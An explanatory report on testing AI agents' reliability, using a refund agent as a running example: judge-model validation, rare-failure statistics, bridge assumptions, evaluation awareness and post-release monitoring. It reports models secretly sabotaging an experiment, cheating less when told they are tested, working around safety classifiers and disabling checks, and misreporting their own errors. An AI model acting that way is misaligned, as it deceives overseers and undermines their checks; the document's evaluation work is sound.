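Anthropic has released two open-source tools that automate most of these steps, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025. The tester gives Petri a short description of a situation to explore, called a seed instruction, either writing one or picking from the more than 170 that come with the tool. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model then invents a user, writes a system prompt for the model under test, and talks to that model for up to 30 turns, simulating any tools. A judge model scores the transcript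 from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites the messages behind each score.

Petri is better at finding problems than at measuring how often they occur. Unless the tester turns this feature off, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else when the target resists, so a high score may only mean that the target eventually gave way. Anthropic called its first results, from 14 models and 111 seeds, very provisional, and recommended reading transcripts as well as tracking scores.

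*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage method for counting how often a behaviour appears in test transcripts. A model expands the tester's description of the behaviour, then writes scenarios meant to bring it out. A model then plays the user and the tools in each scenario, and a judge model scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main output is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

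To check that Bloom detects real differences, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten quirks. Bloom separated nine of the quirky models from ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

The elicitation rate depends on which models run the test. One comparison changed only the model playing the user. With GPT-5 in that role, a target told to become more and more enthusiastic scored about 1 point above an ordinary one. With other models, the gap was about 6 points. The rate also comes from scenarios written to provoke the behaviour, in conversations that can continue until it appears, so it probably overstates how often a shop's ordinary customers would see it.

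A more serious problem for the refund agent is that Bloom simulates the tools, so another model would generate the payment provider's responses. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues themselves consider Bloom less suitable for checking whether an agent actually completed a task. The shop could use Bloom to write scenarios, but it should connect the agent to the payment provider's test system and check the results against that system's ledger.

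Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Bloom now generates seeds and scoring dimensions for Petri to use, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. An add-on called Dish suits the shop better than Petri alone because it tests an agent inside its real harness, with its real system prompt and tools.

### Checking the judge against people

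To validate a judge model, two or more people label a sample of transcripts using the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include transcripts that the judge passed, or nobody will find the cases it missed. The sample should also exclude transcripts used to refine the rubric.

The tester needs two figures from this comparison. Sensitivity is how often the judge flags a transcript that contains the behaviour, and specificity is how often it passes a transcript that doesn't. Vendors often report a single agreement figure instead, which can hide low sensitivity. If 2% of transcripts contain a false announcement, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 98% of the time but misses every false announcement.

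Cohen's kappa would be zero for this judge, because it corrects for chance agreement. But kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% has a kappa of 0.87 if half the sample shows the behaviour, but 0.55 if only 2.3% of it does. A vendor could validate its judge on a balanced sample, report a kappa of 0.87, and then use the judge where false announcements are rare.

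Claude Opus 4.1's scores in Bloom had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with human scores across 40 transcripts. But Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a judge could score nearly everything two points too high, pushing many transcripts over the threshold of 7, and still correlate very well with human scores. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that the judge and humans agreed most on the low and high ones. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, however, so they are weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on any one behaviour.

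People also disagree with each other. In the audit of the SycEval benchmark, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues had four people label 48 replies. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of people. On replies that all four labelled the same way, the judge's kappa was 0.93. Most of its apparent errors were on replies that people also disagreed about, so a clearer rubric would probably help more than a better judge.

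### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge may be biased towards its own text. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch graded the tasks by hand, so this preference did not distort its scores, but it could distort a test in which the agent and the judge are the same model.

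*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this bias in answers to medical questions by comparing how a judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding that information offers little protection.

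Some of what researchers measure as self-preference may be uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by an average of almost 99%. But on a multiple-choice knowledge test, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

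The cause makes little difference to the shop. A model that mistakes a pending payment for a completed refund could falsely announce the refund as the agent and then approve that announcement as the judge. In these studies, judges compared or chose between answers, so the bias may be smaller when a judge uses a rubric to answer a plain factual question. It is still sensible to choose a judge from a different developer and to measure its errors on the refund agent's own transcripts.

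### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge flags some real cases and some false alarms. If *r* is the true rate:

flagged rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a tester runs the refund agent once in each of 3,000 different payment time-outs, and the judge flags 150 transcripts, or 5%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimated true rate is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. That is 69 false announcements. The judge caught about 62 of them, and the other 88 flags are false alarms.

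This estimate is very sensitive to the specificity. If it were really 95%, false alarms alone would explain all the flags and the true rate would be zero. At 98%, the rate would be 3.4%. The tester knows the specificity only from a sample of labelled transcripts, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in that sample:

| What the interval allows for | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Chance in the 3,000 runs only | 1.4% to 3.2% |
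| Also the judge's errors, measured on 100 false and 200 honest transcripts | 0% to 5.1% |
| Also the judge's errors, measured on 100 false and 2,000 honest transcripts | 1.1% to 3.5% |

When a behaviour is rare, labelling additional honest transcripts can therefore narrow the interval much more than running the agent again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) constructs intervals that include both sources of error, and notes that evaluations typically report a single figure without an interval.

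The correction also becomes unstable with a poor judge. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity 70%, the bottom of the fraction is 0.3, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes more than three points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model. Suppose version 4.3 of the refund agent has the same true rate as version 4.2, but its wording causes the judge to wrongly flag slightly more good transcripts, so specificity falls to 96%. A tester who still used 97% would get 3.4% for version 4.3 and wrongly conclude that it was worse.

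With only 150 flags, the shop could have people read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the 2,850 that the judge passed. Suppose they confirm 62 of the flags and find no false announcements in a sample of 500. The judge then probably missed no more than 17, so the rate in these 3,000 runs is between 2.1% and 2.6%. The shop would still have to allow for chance variation in which time-outs it tested.

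### What zero failures shows

Suppose a later version makes no false announcements in 3,000 independent runs drawn from the shop's ordinary mix of conversations, and people have checked the transcripts. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false announcements is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is just under 0.1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.

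The shop has 50,000 conversations a month, so a rate of 0.1% would still mean 50 misinformed customers a month. To bring the bound down to one customer a month, the tester would need about 150,000 runs without a failure. If a judge with 90% sensitivity, rather than people, had checked the transcripts, the bound for 3,000 runs would rise to about 0.11%, or 55 customers a month.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

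The calculation above assumes independent runs. A vendor might instead write 100 scenarios and run each one 20 times. If the agent handles a scenario well once, it will probably handle it well again, so the extra runs provide less information than new scenarios would.

The within-scenario correlation *ρ* measures this overlap. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario has the same result. For *n* runs in total and *m* runs per scenario, the equivalent number of independent runs is:

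*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, the vendor's test gives as much information as 2,000/10.5, or about 190, independent runs. If there were no failures, the upper bound would be about 1.6%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 independent runs. For the shop, these bounds correspond to about 790 and 75 misinformed customers a month. The vendor can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, so it would have to use earlier tests in which the agent sometimes failed.

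More repeats would hardly help. Even a million runs of each scenario would give only as much information as 200 independent runs, while a single run in each of 2,000 scenarios would give ten times as much. The scenarios must also be substantially different. One of Bloom's settings produces 50 test cases by writing ten scenarios and four variations on each, and a tester should treat these as ten groups when calculating the interval.

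Repeating a test helps to explain failures. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that some consistently brought out the behaviour while others consistently didn't. Scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages, where small differences in the conversation could change the result.

### Average success and success every time

With repeated runs, a vendor can report the average success rate or the share of scenarios in which the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts. The latter is the pass^*k* score used for the airline agents earlier. Two invented agents with the same average can have very different scores:

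| | Average success | Success on all 5 attempts | Success on at least 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario | 90% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| Agent B always succeeds in 90% of scenarios and never in the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average is the right figure for estimating how many customers the refund agent will misinform, because each customer usually has one conversation. The all-attempts score is more useful if the same situation recurs and every failure is serious. Agent B has the higher all-attempts score, but it will misinform customers in its bad scenarios every time. The third column is useful only if somebody can pick out the good attempt, which a customer can't do.

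To estimate the all-attempts score, the tester should calculate an estimate for each scenario, then average the results. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a scenario, an unbiased estimate for that scenario is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For 18 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 5, this is 8,568/15,504, or 55%. Raising the overall average to the power *k* can give the wrong score. For the two agents together, the average is 90%, which would give 59%, but the true score is about 75%.

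An average over rubric items can also be mistaken for a success rate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the two leading models 65% because their work met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The work on every task would still have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Running 150,000 tests is often too expensive, so researchers try to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. One way is to test risky situations more heavily and then weight the results by how often those situations occur. If time-outs occur in 2% of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations, they affect 1,000 a month. After 3,000 independent simulated time-outs without a failure, the shop could expect time-outs to leave at most about one customer a month misinformed. This assumes that the shop knows how common time-outs are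 and that the simulated ones resemble real ones. The tests also provide no evidence about the other 49,000 conversations.

Another way is to extrapolate from the riskiest scenarios in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the largest probabilities among many more queries.

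In their method, the riskiest queries fall roughly on a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. In practice, this means that each time the tester looks at queries ten times rarer, the logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor. In this invented example for the refund agent, the tester has measured the top two rows and forecast the others:

| Share of scenarios at least this risky | Chance of a false announcement in one run |
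|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% |

The natural logarithm of 0.1% is −6.9 and that of 1% is −4.6, so the logarithm shrinks in magnitude by a factor of 1.5. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives −3.1, which corresponds to 4.6%, and so on. A tester who had tried only a few hundred scenarios would therefore expect some of a month's customers to put the agent in situations where it fails more than one time in ten.

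Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. But the method assumes that the test scenarios come from the same mix as real use and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Both assumptions could fail if the test leaves out a kind of situation that occurs in real use. It is also hard to measure a 0.1% chance of bad behaviour in a single scenario, because this takes thousands of runs or access to the model's output probabilities. Such a forecast is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for backing a contractual promise.

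### What a reported rate must state

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends stating whether a rate is corrected, how the tester measured the judge's errors, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. A buyer also needs to know what the tester ran and what counted as a failure. A complete report on the time-out test might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
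|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 with the shop's prompt, memory and payment tool |
| Behaviour | A message announces a refund that is not in the ledger at that moment (full rubric attached) |
| Situations | Payment time-outs, simulated from a random sample of last year's orders |
| Runs | 3,040 scenarios, run once each at the normal temperature; 40 runs crashed and are excluded |
| Score | Share of runs with at least one false announcement |
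| Judge | Model and version; sensitivity 90% and specificity 97%, from 100 false and 200 honest transcripts of this agent |
| Result | 5.0% flagged, 2.3% after correction |
| 95% interval | 0% to 5.1%, including chance in the runs and error in the judge's figures |

If a tool such as Bloom generated the scenarios, the report should also include the tool's configuration and the models it used. For repeated runs, the report should give the number of scenarios, the number of runs in each, and how the interval accounts for clustering.

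The crashed runs belong in the report because they could change the result. If all 40 had ended in a false announcement, the estimated rate would be 3.6%. The crashes might equally come from a fault in the test. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models for Epoch, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, as Hong and colleagues describe.

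## Whether test results hold in real use

The time-out test put the refund agent's rate of false announcements at about 2.3%, but only in simulated time-outs. To apply that figure to live customers, the shop has to assume that the agent treats them the way it treated the simulated customers. An assumption like this, which links behaviour in tests to behaviour in deployment, is called a bridge assumption.

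### Two agents that no test can separate

In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Liu argues that testers need bridge assumptions. Suppose the payment provider's test system can reply that a payment succeeded, failed or timed out. The live system has a fourth reply, "pending review", for refunds that the provider wants to check for fraud, but the tester has access only to the test system.

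Now imagine two versions of the agent. When a payment is pending, the careful version tells the customer so, and the careless version announces the refund. In every other situation, the two behave identically. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The tester judges an agent by its transcripts, and no test transcript contains a pending payment.
2. Both versions therefore produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities.
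3. Any rule for passing or failing agents on those transcripts must pass both versions equally often. If the careful one passes 95% of the time, so does the careless one.
4. In deployment, only the careful version keeps the vendor's promise. If 3% of conversations involve a pending payment, the careless version misinforms 1,500 of the shop's 50,000 customers a month.

More runs or a better judge model wouldn't help, because the transcripts contain no difference to find. The argument holds only if deployment contains a bad situation that the tests can't reach, and nothing else the tester knows rules out an agent that behaves differently there.

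If the tests can reach the situation but rarely do, the tester can find the problem with enough runs. Liu shows that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of test runs that reach the situation. According to Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a tester sampling at random needs about 3/ε runs for a 95% chance of meeting the situation at least once, by the same arithmetic as the upper bound after zero failures. If the situation comes up once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about 30,000 runs.

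Rare situations are most dangerous when they are rare only in the tests. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that engineers tested on very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. If the situation makes up a share δ of real use, then however the tester estimates the failure rate from *m* random test runs:

average error ≥ (δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here *L* is the difference between the failure rates inside and outside the situation, and the average is over a safe and an unsafe agent that differ only in that situation. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the situation never comes up in testing, and the tester can only guess whether the agent is the safe one. The guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least half the true gap, δ*L*, which gives the factor of 1/4 in the formula.

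Suppose pending payments come up in one of every 10,000 test runs but in 3% of live conversations, and the careless version always fails when they do. After 1,000 test runs, the average error is at least 0.68 percentage points, or about 340 customers a month.

Srivastava also proves that choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case, where the dangerous inputs are scattered at random among all possible ones. Ordinary faults are seldom scattered like that. For example, a tester who read the payment provider's documentation would find the "pending review" reply and could test it. A dishonest vendor is a harder problem because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can make a system react to a secret signal that no tester with realistic computing power could find.

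### Which bridge assumptions are plausible

Liu names three kinds of bridge assumption and leaves room for others. The last row below is one that most tests rely on:

| Assumption | Refund example | When it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reach every situation that matters | The tester adds "pending review" to the test system | When people can list the situations |
| The system's structure rules out different behaviour elsewhere | Only the harness can announce a refund, and it checks the ledger first | When somebody has checked the software that enforces it |
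| Trusted evidence other than behaviour rules it out | Measurements of the model's internal activations | For a few narrow properties so far |
| The agent does not react to the differences between tests and real use | It treats simulated customers like real ones | Less and less, for the newest models |

*Matched pairs* of test cases can cover conditions that ordinary cases never vary. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) takes a request that an agent is allowed to fulfill, such as sharing a home camera's video, and changes one fact, such as whether the resident has consented. If the resident has consented in every test case, an agent that checks for consent looks the same as one that doesn't. The shop could pair refund requests that differ only in whether the return deadline has passed. This method works well for conditions that somebody has written down, but it can't reveal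 a condition nobody thought of.

The shop can still calculate a limit on how much untested situations could change the failure rate. *agent-risk* (2026) derives this limit for an agent whose behaviour depends only on a recorded cue, such as the payment provider's reply, and on chance. Suppose the tests covered the replies that occur in 97% of live conversations, and false announcements after those replies would affect 0.4% of all live conversations. The other 3% involve untested replies, so the overall rate must lie between 0.4%, if the agent never makes a false announcement after them, and 3.4%, if it always does.

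This calculation is useful because the shop can get the 3% from the payment provider's records without running the agent. But if the agent also reacts to something that nobody recorded, which could be as trivial as the simulated customers' made-up email addresses, the test evidence alone puts no limit on the rate in deployment.

Where available, a structural restriction, meaning a limit enforced by the software around the agent, is the strongest reason to expect test results to hold in real use. It still depends on the software recognising what it is supposed to block. Software that stops the agent from writing "your refund has been issued" might let "you're all set" through, even if a customer would take both to mean the same thing.

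Liu's proof shows that an agent like the careless version is possible, but not that it is likely. Models usually carry habits over between similar situations, so an agent that is honest about time-outs will probably be honest about pending payments too. But they don't always. For example, the model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers about fishing trips but none about road trips. Similarity justifies some confidence, but the shop should still test pending payments.

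### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines the last assumption in the table, because an agent that recognises tests may be more careful in them than with customers, even if the tests cover every kind of payment problem.

Researchers measure whether a model recognizes a test by counting how often it mentions one in its written reasoning, or by looking for signs of recognition in its internal activations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) counted mentions in a simulated AI laboratory, where the agent had to run an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. No non-Google model did so in more than two.

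Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, 7 of the 12 where it mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These runs therefore provide almost no evidence that awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The direction of any effect is also unclear. A model might behave worse in a test if it thinks the scenario is fictional and nobody can get hurt, and the test would then overstate the danger.

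Developers now report on models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness, meaning awareness that a model puts into words, in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used measurements of the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's recognition of a test was linked to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

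These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, where cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because if awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, readers need to know whether those choices made the model look safer than it is. The 43% also applies only to audit scenarios, which may look more like tests than ordinary customer conversations do.

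Outside evaluators have run into the same problem. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, METR gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals. METR noted that artificial traps are less informative if a model can recognise them. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

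Developers can't easily train away a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which this awareness rose even though researchers had removed every example that showed it.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

The most direct way to measure the effect of awareness is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

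| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. The result covers one task and one added line, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits another observation in the same post. Across a set of planted traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it still cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that contained an unintended loophole. A buyer who saw only the trap results could easily conclude that Fable 5.2 was three times as honest as Opus 5.5.

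Researchers can also change a model's apparent belief about being tested without changing the prompt. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* finds a direction in the activations of open-weight reasoning models that tracks awareness of being tested, and steers the models towards or away from it. Steering significantly changed the models' safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models, so testers have no standard correction they can apply to every result.

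Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for such experiments. In *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which covers 32,000 runs of six models, test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than awareness of being tested in the model's reasoning did. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

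The shop could run its time-out test with and without a label identifying the conversation as a test. Suppose the agent announces false refunds in 10% of unlabelled runs and 2% of labelled ones. If it recognises 40% of the unlabelled runs as tests and behaves in those as it does in the labelled ones, its rate in the other 60% must be about 15% (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15.3% = 10%). The live rate would then be closer to 15% than to 10%. This correction is rough at best, because the shop would have to estimate the 40% from the agent's reasoning or activations.

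It is mildly reassuring if an agent behaves the same whether or not a run is labelled as a test. Its behaviour may not depend on whether it is being tested, or it may have recognised the unlabelled runs as tests too.

Making tests more realistic is probably a buyer's best remedy. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing awareness during the test. Both need the developer's cooperation, and suppression means the tested model is not quite the one customers will use. Ivanov, who has published a set of tests called LURE, reports in a forum comment that they are indistinguishable from production data. For the refund agent, realism mostly means natural-looking names and order numbers, customers who make typing errors, and a test system that responds at the same speed as the live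 one.

### From one agent to a team

A test of one agent may also fail to predict how several will behave together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. The teams behaved less safely, and the paper attributed much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

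The vendor might later split the refund agent in two, with one agent talking to customers and another handling payments. Even if each had passed every test alone, the first could announce a refund as though the second had confirmed it, while the second relied on the first to wait. The shop should test the pair together, including cases where the payment agent reports a problem that the customer-facing agent has to pass on.

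### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls production evaluations. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off before the last reply, and has a new model write that reply. A judge model then checks the new reply for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI found, for instance, that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web.

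This approach weakens two of the doubts about ordinary tests, because the situations come from real use in roughly their real proportions and the user's messages contain no artificial clues. But past users were talking to an older model, and if the new one replies differently, nobody knows what the user would have said next. New features may also attract kinds of requests that the old conversations don't contain.

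Agents are harder to replay because they take actions that the recording may not cover. If the old refund agent looked up an order and the new one tries to look up a payment, the recording has no result for that lookup. The shop would need to restore copies of the order database and the payment ledger as they were at that moment, then run the new agent on them. It also needs the original conversations, which may have been deleted under the vendor's 30-day rule.

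### Rates in live conversations

A developer can measure behaviour in past conversations instead of trying to predict it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) did this for sycophancy. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from claude.ai in March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

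Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each conversation on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

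Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic attributes the high rate to users pushing back more often in these conversations (21%, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere) and to Claude being sycophantic more often when users push back (18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without).

Pushback can explain only a little of the difference, however. At those rates, an extra 6 points of pushback would raise sycophancy by about half a percentage point, whereas relationships were 16 points above the overall rate. The topic itself, or the one-sided stories that people tell about it, must have had a much larger effect. (The figures also don't quite agree. With pushback in about 16% of conversations, they imply an overall rate of about 10%, not 9%.)

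Even with 38,000 real conversations, the 9% is uncertain because the automated judge makes mistakes. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 95%, the true rate would be about 4.7% overall and about 23.5% for relationships. The judge's errors could therefore halve the overall figure but barely change the finding that the AI does worse on relationships, provided that the judge is equally accurate on every topic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers relied on automated grading and checked by hand only a small subset of conversations that users had agreed to share.

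Neither Claude nor the judge can find out whether the partner was in the wrong, so the judge can only assess whether Claude was more confident than a one-sided account justified. The transcripts also don't show what people did with the advice. The sample covers only people who chose to use Claude. The rate could be very different for a company with different customers or an agent doing a different job.

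Anthropic then used what it had learned about pushback to write training scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the new models, it gave them the first part of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, presented the earlier models' replies as the new models' own, and graded what they wrote next. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved across the other topics.

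This is good evidence of an improvement on difficult cases. But Anthropic acknowledges it can't attribute the change to the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The test also can't show that the live rate for relationships fell from 25% to 12.5%, because Anthropic selected conversations in which an earlier model had failed, all from people who had pressed a feedback button. Only a new random sample of live conversations would show how much the live rate has fallen.

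OpenAI published both offline and live measurements of sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the system card, the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests with live users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline test therefore predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size. This agreement is weaker evidence if both measurements relied on similar judge models, because they would share the same blind spots. It is also a single comparison between two chat models, in which the test conditions were already close to real use.

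Rates from live use also need a clear denominator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long agent task can contain hundreds. If each task had 500 completions and the incidents were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would affect nearly 5% of tasks. The incidents were probably concentrated in fewer tasks, but the rate per completion doesn't show how many.

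The monitoring found no cases of long-term strategic deception. But according to the same card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the monitoring results are weaker evidence that no deception occurred.

### Monitoring after release

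In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make the case for continuing to measure AI systems after release. The report comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings that can't reproduce the variety of real use, and a model may respond differently to the same input each time. Monitoring can show whether the system works as expected and whether it has unexpected effects in a new setting.

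The report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The false-refund promise falls mainly under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. A dashboard that tracks whether the refund agent is online and answering quickly would cover only operations, so it could show no problems while the agent misinformed customers.

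NIST AI 800-4 is a survey of problems, so a vendor can't sensibly claim to comply with it. Rao and colleagues say best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage, and they list detecting drift and identifying deceptive behaviour among the unsolved problems. They also leave open who should monitor, how often, and how to divide the work between software and people.

Some of these questions are easy to answer for the refund agent, because the shop can compare its chat messages with the payment ledger every night. The ledger provides ground truth, which Anthropic's researchers did not have when they studied advice about relationships.

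Monitoring catches a false message only after somebody has received it. The shop can limit the harm by giving the agent a small share of conversations at first. At 1,000 conversations a month, the careless version would misinform about 30 customers with pending payments, instead of 1,500, before the shop had to decide whether to expand. The shop would probably also discover the "pending review" reply during a small launch and could then add it to its tests.

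### Hidden objectives and evidence from inside the model

Some failures are too serious to discover in this way. Seth and Sankarapu focus mainly on these, and especially on claims that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that tests can't support such claims, for reasons that parallel Liu's. A model that hides an objective during testing corresponds to the careless agent, and evaluation awareness would let it tell when to hide. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

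Their proposed remedy is for developers to support a claim with three kinds of evidence from model internals. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, would predict whether a prompt triggers the property. Activation patching would identify the components that produce the behaviour by altering them and checking that the behaviour changes. Comparing the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism appeared during that training.

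Probes show promise for detecting deception. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would flag about ten honest responses for every deceptive one it caught. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind contest in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data, though the difference in access makes it hard to tell how much the tools helped.

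Liu's argument may also apply to internal evidence. Researchers get activations by running a model on some input, and a mechanism that responds only to an untested situation may leave no trace on the tested ones. Srivastava proves that a tester with a good enough probe can estimate deployment risk. But that tester can also use samples from deployment, which the testers in the earlier results don't have, so part of the advantage comes from seeing real use. Under Srivastava's formula, if a probe is right 95% of the time, about 1.2 million samples would guarantee an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, though fewer might be enough in practice.

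Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap alone, and that internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence. They hope that agreement between three methods will make it less fragile. Their pilot is narrower than their argument, since it would cover only claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, and would exclude claims that nobody can check on held-out examples. Even a successful pilot would not prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

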